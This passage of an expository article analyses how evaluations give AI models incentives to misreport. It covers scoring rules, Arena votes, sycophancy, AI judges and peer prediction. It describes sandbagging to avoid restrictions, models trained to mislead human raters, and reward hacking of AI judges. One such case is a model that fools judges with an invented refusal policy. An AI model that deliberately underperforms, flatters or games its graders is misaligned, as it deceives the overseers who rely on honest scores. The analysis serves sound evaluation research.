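If γ is 0.05, L is 1 and the adviser has no outside interest, honesty is guaranteed as long as ε is below 0.025. Doubling all payments doubles both γ and L, so larger payments can outweigh an outside interest but can't compensate for an evaluator who is too easily influenced. These results are mathematical, and Della Penna leaves measuring the quantities in real systems to future work.

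### When a low score pays

So far, we have assumed for every metric that a better score is worth more. This may not be true if a high score leads to restrictions, such as limits on who can use a model.

Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and restrictions apply to any model that scores above 60. The model can avoid the restrictions by answering ten questions wrong on purpose, and this is its best response whenever avoiding them is worth more than ten points of score.

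A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent misreporting when a model benefits from a worse score. If the model assigns an event a probability of 0.7, it can maximize its expected Brier penalty by reporting 0, which raises the penalty from 0.21 to 0.70. An evaluator might notice such extreme errors, since a model that gets far fewer than a quarter of four-option questions right can probably identify the correct answers and is avoiding them. But an evaluator can't detect a model that answers at random or copies a weaker model's answers this way. Any rule based only on the answers must give it the same score as a model that gives those answers because it can't do better. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the model's performance on the same skills when nothing depends on the score.

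## Human preference votes

Many requests to a language model, such as writing a wedding speech, have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask people which of two replies they prefer. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. A visitor types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks one. Developers collect similar data from thumbs-up buttons and paid raters. They often use it to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

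A vote records which reply someone preferred, based on what they noticed. A misreport can win votes if people like something about it and don't notice what is false.

### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more, and two models can be compared even if they never meet. It then rescales the strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one model beats another with probability w, the gap between their ratings is

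400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

A 55% win rate is therefore worth about 35 points, and a 64% win rate about 100.

### When a misreport wins votes

Suppose a model believes its answer with probability p. It can hedge honestly or state the answer as a fact. The hedged reply wins half its votes against a typical rival. If voters notice no error, the flat statement wins more often than the hedged reply, by a margin g. If they notice that the answer is wrong, it wins less often, by a margin c. Voters catch a share d of wrong answers, so the chance that they catch this one is f = (1 − p)d. The flat statement's expected advantage is

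g(1 − f) − cf = g − (g + c)f

Dropping the hedge therefore pays whenever f is below g/(g + c).

For example, if g is 10 percentage points and c is 40, the limit is 20%. The table shows the win rate of the flat statement, compared with 50% for the honest reply. In the bottom row, the model has identified the claim as false, and the honest reply omits it.

| Model's confidence | Voters catch 10% of errors | Catch 30% | Catch 80% | Catch all |
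|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 56% | 55% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| 0% | 55% | 45% | 20% | 10% |

If voters catch 30% of errors, a model that is 60% sure gains about 28 rating points by hiding its doubt. Better checking removes that gain, but a model that is 90% sure still does better by claiming certainty, even when voters catch every error. This is because voters can't tell from a single correct answer that "certainly" should have been "probably".

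The same formula applies to *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Someone who already holds a false belief is unlikely to notice the error when a model agrees with it, so d is close to zero. Agreeing then improves the model's expected vote even if the user enjoys the agreement only slightly.

### How people and reward models treat hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities along with the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time when it began either confidently or with a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about overreliance beyond English.

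Looking up a doubtful answer is sensible, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people dislike hedges. But Zhou and colleagues also examined human preference datasets used in training and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, most near the top of a standard leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

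A good reward model would score a correct answer higher without a hedge and a wrong answer higher with one. The language model would then gain by dropping the hedge only above a certain level of confidence, as it would under a penalty for wrong answers. If the reward model scores unhedged answers higher in both cases, the language model never gains by hedging.

Fein and colleagues found a partial fix. They calculated the average difference between the reward models' internal activations for hedged and flat answers, then removed the activations' component in that direction before calculating the reward. Afterward, each reward model tended to favor flat answers on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where it had not. The fix needs few labeled examples and caused no significant loss of accuracy on a general test. This kind of correction did not work for sycophancy.

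### Training for approval

An early experiment tested whether this incentive changes what models do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, one reward model was trained on Arena votes and another on people's judgments of arguments. Programs earned a reward for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people checked code. The researchers then hired people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

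| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was at least partly responsible.

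The evaluators had little time, and on the passages they were not much better than chance even before training. Their pay also encouraged overconfidence. For programs, a judgment stated with 100% confidence earned them $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, so an evaluator with no idea could expect $5 from claiming certainty but only $2 from saying 50%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and advise against treating the stated confidences as probabilities.

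El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for approval more directly. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, each based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for the version with comments.

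| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were prompted to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

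The paper's headline figures make the link look stronger than it is. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from training without comments and the rise from training with them. The percentages are also relative, so the reported 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

The false claims also cannot explain most of the extra votes. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.9 points in win rate, while the share with false claims rose by 0.3 points. Even if each additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the false claims would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. The audience mostly rewarded something else, and the false claims appear to have increased along with it. In 520 of 925 comparisons, real people also said that the trained Llama's pitch would make them more likely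 to buy, a lead of about 43 rating points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

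The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and completed the release on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

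OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it did not report what happened when it removed the thumbs data alone, so its account doesn't show how much of the change came from votes. The episode still shows that user approval in tests is a poor check on a model trained for user approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

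### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also gain from choosing which model to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. A developer that releases only the highest-scoring variant benefits from luck, as does someone who submits multiple entries to a forecasting contest.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

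Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test several variants. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. The objection is fair, and the paper's summaries of the simulation are inconsistent, with one giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and another about 50 for 20. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

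Luck affects scores more when there are fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Arena pointed out that fresh votes after release remove this advantage.

They don't remove the advantage of finding the variant whose style voters like best. Arena argued that any gain beyond luck must come from real improvements and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds only if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best one. Meta's leading entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for human preference. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customization clear. Arena then added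 the publicly released version separately.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately, so the leaderboard doesn't show how many variants a developer tried before choosing one.

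### Adjusting for style

Arena's main repair for style is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

For length, z is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The method fits γ along with the models' strengths, and also fits a separate effect for each of headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

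In April 2025, Arena added emoji use and tone to the factors its adjusted ranking controls for. Very positive replies had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Meta's customized Llama 4 entry dropped in the adjusted ranking. These results come from ordinary votes rather than an experiment, so the very positive replies may also have been better in other ways.

Style control weakens the incentive to pad replies, but γ is an average across questions. Where voters care about length more than average, a longer reply still raises a model's score. Where they care less, the adjustment gives shorter replies too much credit, so a developer can gain by cutting useful detail. Arena found that style worked differently in its search leaderboard and stopped applying the adjustment there by default in August 2025.

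More importantly, none of these adjustments checks whether a reply is true. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as false attribution and deceptive completion. These measures need auditing too. Until September 2026, for example, Arena's "steerability" score for agents measured only whether a model fixed its mistakes after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit.

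### Raters who misstate their preferences

So far the voters have been sincere. But a rater who wants to change how a model behaves may do better by exaggerating.

Suppose five raters score how cautious a model should be, and their ideal levels are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer uses the average, honest reports give 5. The rater who wants 7 can report 17 and move the average to 7. If the developer uses the median instead, the result stays at 5 however high a score that rater reports. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting.

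*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case for one of them, a single rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

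However, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth for ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and either rule can serve the group very badly.

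Their repair estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. It is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater compares more replies. It also avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior independently. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because making replies shorter may also make them less cautious. The method can also need a lot of data, because one term in its error bound grows with the number of raters. Keeping that term constant with ten times as many raters requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each.

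These results are mathematical and don't show how often raters lie. On Arena, a more likely problem is that a voter who favors a particular company tries to find out which model is which. Arena discards votes from conversations where the user asks a model to identify itself, which were less than 4% of the total in July 2025. It also removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

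### What better raters can fix

Preference votes measure qualities that accuracy and calibration metrics miss, such as whether people find a reply clear, pleasant and suited to what they asked. A correct explanation is not much use if nobody can follow it. A wedding speech may contain no facts to misreport, so its quality depends mostly on whether it pleases the reader. El and Zou's results partly fit this view, since most of the extra votes came from something other than false claims.

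The conflict arises when replies contain claims that voters can't easily check. Giving raters more time, relevant expertise or a fact-checker raises the share of errors they catch. In the earlier table, a model that is 60% sure gains by bluffing when voters catch 30% of errors and loses when they catch 80%. Wen and colleagues' comparison with a reward for true correctness also supports this, but they note that careful judgments by experts without time limits are too expensive for large-scale training. Arena has had a separate leaderboard for expert-level questions since November 2025, but it selects difficult prompts (5.5% of the total) and doesn't verify the answers.

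Fact-checking also leaves models an incentive to overstate answers that are probably right. The harm builds up over many answers, so a vote on one reply can't measure it. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people answered 50 questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. In one version, the AI was confidently wrong on five of the first 20 questions. These participants scored worse than those with a well-calibrated AI, even on later questions where their own AI's confidence was accurate again. An evaluator can capture this harm by scoring the model's stated confidence on checkable claims with a proper scoring rule, and using votes for the qualities only readers can judge.

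## AI judges and text comparison scores

Because careful human ratings are expensive, developers often grade free text with a program that compares each text, called the *candidate*, with a reference such as a summary written by a person. The oldest of these metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases the two texts share. BERTScore compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent words in context. Many newer evaluations use an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to read both texts and grade the candidate.

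Word-overlap scores are easy to game. The sentence "The bridge is not safe" contains every word of "The bridge is safe", so a candidate that reverses the reference's conclusion can score almost as well as an exact copy. An AI judge would normally detect the difference, but it may also give higher scores for qualities unrelated to the content.

### Agreement with people and resistance to manipulation

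If good reviews tend to be long, a word count will correlate fairly well with human ratings of ordinary reviews, but anyone can raise the count by adding filler.

Xu and colleagues tested how well metrics agree with human ratings and resist manipulation on seven datasets. Three contain reviews, one of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and two of students' homework. Two contain summaries, and two contain long answers to questions, one of them medical. Four datasets include numerical human ratings of each text, and for these the researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric and the human raters put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

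They then changed the candidates in twelve ways. Six of the changes are *degradations*, which remove or corrupt information and should lower the score. The other six are *manipulations*, which add no information and should not raise it.

| Type | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Random replacement | Swap in a text about a different task |
| Degradation | Sentence deletion | Delete every other sentence |
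| Degradation | Deletion and completion | Delete every other sentence and have a model fill the gaps from what is left |
| Degradation | Surface report | Write a new review from the paper's abstract alone |
| Degradation | Extreme compression | Cut the text to a tenth of its length |
| Degradation | Opinion flip | Change "accept" to "reject" but keep the vocabulary |
| Manipulation | Rephrasing | Have a model rewrite the text in a particular style |
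| Manipulation | Meaningless elongation | Add the same empty sentences to every text |
| Manipulation | Positive shift | Make every opinion more favorable |
| Manipulation | Negative shift | Make every opinion less favorable |
| Manipulation | Hedging | "The method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit" |
| Manipulation | Exaggeration | "A reasonable approach" becomes "a groundbreaking contribution" |

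For each change and dataset, Xu and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the texts' scores before and after the change. The test divides the average difference in score by its standard error. A metric failed a degradation test if its scores did not fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its scores rose significantly, both at the 5% level. Not every change suited every dataset, so there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

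A noisy metric tends to pass manipulation tests and fail degradation tests, so an auditor needs to look at both. Suppose a manipulation raises the average score of 200 texts by 0.1. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the t-value is 2.8 and the metric fails the manipulation test. With a standard deviation of 2, the t-value is only 0.7 and the metric passes.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
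|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM (information, token level) | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI (information, whole text) | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Information, statement level | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The AI judges agreed best with people, but manipulations raised their scores in most of the tests. The last three metrics estimate how much information the candidate shares with the reference. TVD-MI passed every manipulation test, but this may partly reflect noise, since it also missed 15 degradations. The statement-level metric missed only three degradations, so noise is a less likely explanation for its manipulation results.

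The older metrics did worse than the judges even on ordinary text. On one set of student reviews, ROUGE and BLEU correlated negatively with human ratings (−0.24 and −0.33). Adding filler raised BLEU by 0.41 standard deviations on those reviews but lowered it by 0.53 on news summaries. Cutting the ICLR reviews to a tenth of their length raised BERTScore by 1.33 standard deviations.

### What the judges rewarded

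On one of the question-answering datasets, hedging every claim raised the grades GPT-5-mini gave by 0.39 standard deviations, and exaggerating every claim raised them by 0.24. The hedged and exaggerated versions can't both be honest, so GPT-5-mini gave a higher grade to at least one misreport. Plain rephrasing also raised grades on that dataset, so the likely cause of all three increases is that a language model had polished the prose.

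A clearer text may deserve a higher grade if the evaluator cares about style. Xu and colleagues count that higher grade as a failure because they want the metric to measure information. An evaluator who cares about both could grade style and information separately.

For the question-answering datasets, the surface reports were new replies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from minimal context, such as the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these 0.69 standard deviations above the originals on general questions and 1.18 above on medical ones. GPT-5-mini graded them 0.51 and 1.01 above. A fluent reply by a capable model could sometimes be better than the original, and humans rated only the originals, so these figures don't show how much of the increase was a mistake. None of the information metrics scored the surface reports significantly higher than the originals, but they often failed to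 score them lower.

### Measuring shared information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a student and an instructor review the same large set of homework submissions, and each judges whether the proof in each submission is sound. Their pairs of verdicts can be counted in a two-by-two table.

| | Instructor: sound | Instructor: flawed |
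|---|---|---|
| Student: sound | 60% | 5% |
| Student: flawed | 20% | 15% |

Now pair each student review with the instructor's review of a different submission, chosen at random. The student calls 65% of proofs sound and the instructor calls 80% sound, so both say "sound" in 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of these unrelated pairs. The other three cells become 13%, 28% and 7%. Every cell differs by 8 percentage points from its value in the matched pairs. The total-variation form of mutual information is half the sum of these differences:

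½ (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.16

If the student's verdicts were unrelated to the instructor's, matched and unrelated pairs would look the same and the mutual information would be zero.

Scoring the student by simple agreement would reward misreporting here. An honest student agrees with the instructor 75% of the time, but one who calls every proof sound agrees 80% of the time. Subtracting the student's rate of agreement with unrelated reviews from the score removes this incentive.

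| Student's verdicts | Agreement, matched | Agreement, unrelated | Difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 59% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half of "flawed" verdicts changed to "sound" | 77.5% | 69.5% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always "sound" | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Every verdict reversed | 25% | 41% | −0.16 | 0.16 |

The *data-processing inequality* says that no rewriting of the candidate can increase its mutual information with the reference, provided the rewriter has no other information about the task. Anyone who has the original text could produce the rewritten version themselves, so the rewritten version cannot tell them anything more. If X is the candidate, Y the reference and σ the rewriting, then

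I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Reversing every verdict leaves the mutual information at 0.16, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it. The difference in agreement falls to −0.16, because it credits only verdicts that match the reference. This rule penalizes reversals, but it also makes the score depend on the reference being right. If the instructor were usually wrong, an accurate student would get a negative score.

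### Estimating it for long texts

A table of the possible outcomes for two binary verdicts has four cells, but a similar table for two essays would have far too many to fill in. Researchers instead use language models to estimate the mutual information between the essays.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduced GEM, which uses the probability that a language model gives to the reference:

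ln P(reference given candidate) − ln P(reference)

If the reference is twice as likely given the candidate as without it, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Shared style would also raise the score, so another model first rewrites both texts in a standard form. A variant gives the model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, in both cases, so that a review gains little by repeating the abstract. GEM needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

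Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid this requirement with TVD-MI. They ask a language model whether two texts describe the same source, for both matched and unrelated pairs. The score is the share of matched pairs it recognizes plus the share of unrelated pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it gets 90% of matched pairs and 80% of unrelated pairs right, the score is 0.70. This question misses some important differences, since two reviews with opposite verdicts still describe the same paper. TVD-MI failed the opinion-flip test on two of the three review datasets.

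The statement-level metric splits each reference into single claims and uses a language model to check whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of claims supported in the matched reference minus the share supported in unrelated references. If a review supports six of ten claims in the matched reference and one in ten elsewhere, it scores 0.5. Generic praise such as "the paper is well written" gains little because it fits many references. A text that tricked the model into answering "yes" to every claim would score zero, though tricking an ordinary judge might earn it full marks.

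Xu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the statement-level metric. The same model failed 20 manipulation tests when it graded texts directly, so the metric's design probably explains most of the improvement.

### When estimation error undoes the guarantee

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but a metric only estimates it. Suppose the metric's expected score is always within ε of the true value, for the original text and for every manipulated version. The manipulated version may score up to ε too high and the original up to ε too low, so

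expected score after manipulation ≤ expected score before + 2ε

In the homework example, changing half the "flawed" verdicts to "sound" cuts the mutual information from 0.16 to 0.08. If ε is 0.05, the metric could score the honest reviews at 0.11 and the changed ones at 0.13, so the misreport would score 0.02 higher. A misreport is certain to score lower than the honest reviews only if it lowers the true mutual information by more than 2ε, which is 0.10 here.

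The bound holds only if ε covers every possible manipulation, including texts unlike any in the language model's training data. No one has measured ε for such texts, and if it is large, the guarantee is weak.

For scores that subtract an unrelated reference, such as TVD-MI and the statement-level metric, the possible gain from misreporting is at most ε. On average, these scores can understate but not overstate the total-variation mutual information, so the possible gain depends on how much the metric undervalues honest texts.

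The metric might undervalue honest uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the instructor's review mentioning a missing base case, compared with 10% for reviews of other submissions. If the metric counts "the base case may be missing" as not supporting that claim, and each reference has ten claims, dropping the "may" raises the model's expected score by (0.3 − 0.1)/10 = 0.02. A model maximizes its expected score by stating as fact any claim that is more likely to appear in this reference than in others, even if the claim is probably false. Because the metric checks only the reference's claims, an invented claim lowers the score only if it fits other references or contradicts something the candidate got right. None of the twelve changes in Xu and colleagues' tests added specific guesses to an intact text.

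The inequality also assumes that the writer adds no information about the task, but a model that can still see the source document can always add more details from it. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could raise its TVD-MI score by including as much source-specific detail as possible, whether or not it helps the reader. They did not test this.

In tests, four simpler kinds of tampering, such as changing the case of letters and adding strings of X's, all raised TVD-MI's scores, by 0.03 to 0.11. The largest increase came from inserting short codes derived from the context, which may have helped the language model link texts about the same source. TVD-MI still distinguished faithful texts from problematic ones fairly well, but it gave higher scores for changes that were no use to a reader.

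### Turning a text into answers on a rubric

Another approach is to convert the text into a set of beliefs and apply a proper scoring rule. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, developed a method for student reviews of homework, using the instructor's reviews as references:

1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "the proof is flawed".
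2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. The share of submissions for which each point is true becomes its *prior*, the probability that someone who hasn't read the submission should give it.
4. The model reads the student's review and records its position on each point in the same way.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's positions with the instructor's.

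One of the rules gives more credit for correct statements that are surprising. The scores below assume that 20% of proofs are flawed.

| Student's review | Proof is flawed | Proof is sound | Expected score with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| No opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof gains nothing by guessing, however badly the language model misreads the student's review, because every reading leads to one of the three rows. Honesty is still optimal for students who know the answer, as long as the model misreads each position less than half the time. Both results require the model to read the instructor's reviews correctly.

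The method assumes that students either know the answer or know nothing beyond the prior. A student who thinks there is a 25% chance that the proof is flawed expects 0.531 for writing "flawed", 0.5 for giving no opinion and 0.469 for writing "sound". The student therefore does best by calling the proof flawed, despite thinking it is probably sound. Wu and Hartline consider the assumption reasonable for homework reviews, where students support their points with evidence. It fits language models poorly, because they often have intermediate levels of confidence. This could be fixed by extracting a probability for each point and using the Brier score, but the language model doing the extraction would then have to turn words such as "likely" into numbers.

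A proper rule can also give points different weight than people do. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose the scores for each point to match the instructor's grades as closely as possible, while ensuring that a student who knows the answer does best by stating it and one who knows nothing does best by giving no opinion. On 516 student reviews from two algorithms courses, the correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the best earlier version. An AI judge reached 0.55 without being fitted to these grades.

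The fitted rule needs graded reviews for each assignment. The data contain only about 23 reviews per assignment, and each point on the list adds six adjustable scores, so the rule may fit new reviews less well. The method suits a large course or a benchmark with many similar questions better than a chatbot that gets a different request each time.

### Models that search for weaknesses

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the changes in advance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimized against a metric might find others, and recommend tests in which an adversary searches for them. Reinforcement learning on the metric's scores is one way to run such a search.

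In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against AI judges that graded replies from 0 to 9 without a reference. The judges had learned to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the final results. When the judges graded without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned close to 9 from them while gpt-oss-120b's grades fell, and using larger judges only delayed this.

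When the judges reasoned before grading, gpt-oss-120b also gave higher grades, because a trained Llama 3.1 8B had learned to trick it. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the trained model refused, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all 100 replies the researchers inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about the trick, but it still gave high grades. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the trained model's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard. This placed the trained model above Gemini 2.5.

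A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did little to predict the effects of training against that judge. A judge that had a rubric but didn't reason scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, and one that reasoned scored 89.3. Training against the non-reasoning judge lowered the grades gpt-oss-120b gave, while training against the reasoning judge raised them through deception.

A reference doesn't prevent this either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Six of the judges were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet one accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. The researchers predicted which flaw a model would exploit first from its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

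replies per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 replies per step, a pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5 accepted replies per step. Models exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first flaw they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. An auditor therefore needs to know what the model tends to write as well as what the judge accepts.

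The experiments used one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It almost never produced the patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training. Without the planted patterns, the model didn't exploit any flaws within 300 steps. A longer run or a more inventive model might still find flaws that the researchers didn't list.

Other kinds of search have had mixed success. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for improving prompts learned to fill explanations with terms the judge favored. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the small sample used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), an automated search alone did not reliably raise grades from a commercial judging service, but it did when the researchers combined it with long, irrelevant additions.

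None of these experiments trained a model against the statement-level metric, so its record of no failures in 30 tests is weaker evidence than if it had held up under such training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a check that would suit that experiment, which is to compare the score with accuracy on an answer key that neither the model nor the judge sees. If the incentive to guess matters in practice, the trained model's texts should contain more specific claims and a larger share of false ones, even as the metric's score rises.

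## Scores computed from other models' answers

Some questions have no answer key or trustworthy reference text. If an evaluator asks several models whether a long program has a security flaw, and nobody has time to check the program, the only evidence is the models' answers. *Peer prediction* scores each answer by how much it helps to predict another party's answer to the same question. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for collecting feedback that nobody can verify. Whether the method rewards honesty depends on what the other parties do.

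### Two reviewers

Suppose models A and B review the same programs, and each privately concludes whether a program is "flawed" or "sound". Each finds flaws in 20% of the programs. B finds a flaw in 40% of the programs where A finds one, and in 15% of the programs where A finds none.

Rewarding A for agreeing with B would encourage misreporting. After finding a flaw, A would match B's answer 40% of the time if it said "flawed" and 60% of the time if it said "sound".

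Peer prediction instead turns A's report into a forecast of B's report. The evaluator forecasts a 40% chance that B will report "flawed" if A reports "flawed", and a 15% chance that B will report "flawed" if A reports "sound". A then receives the Brier penalty for that forecast.

| What A found | What B does | A's expected penalty for "flawed" | A's expected penalty for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
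| Flaw | Reports honestly | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| No flaw | Reports honestly | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| Either | Always says "sound" | 0.160 | 0.023 |

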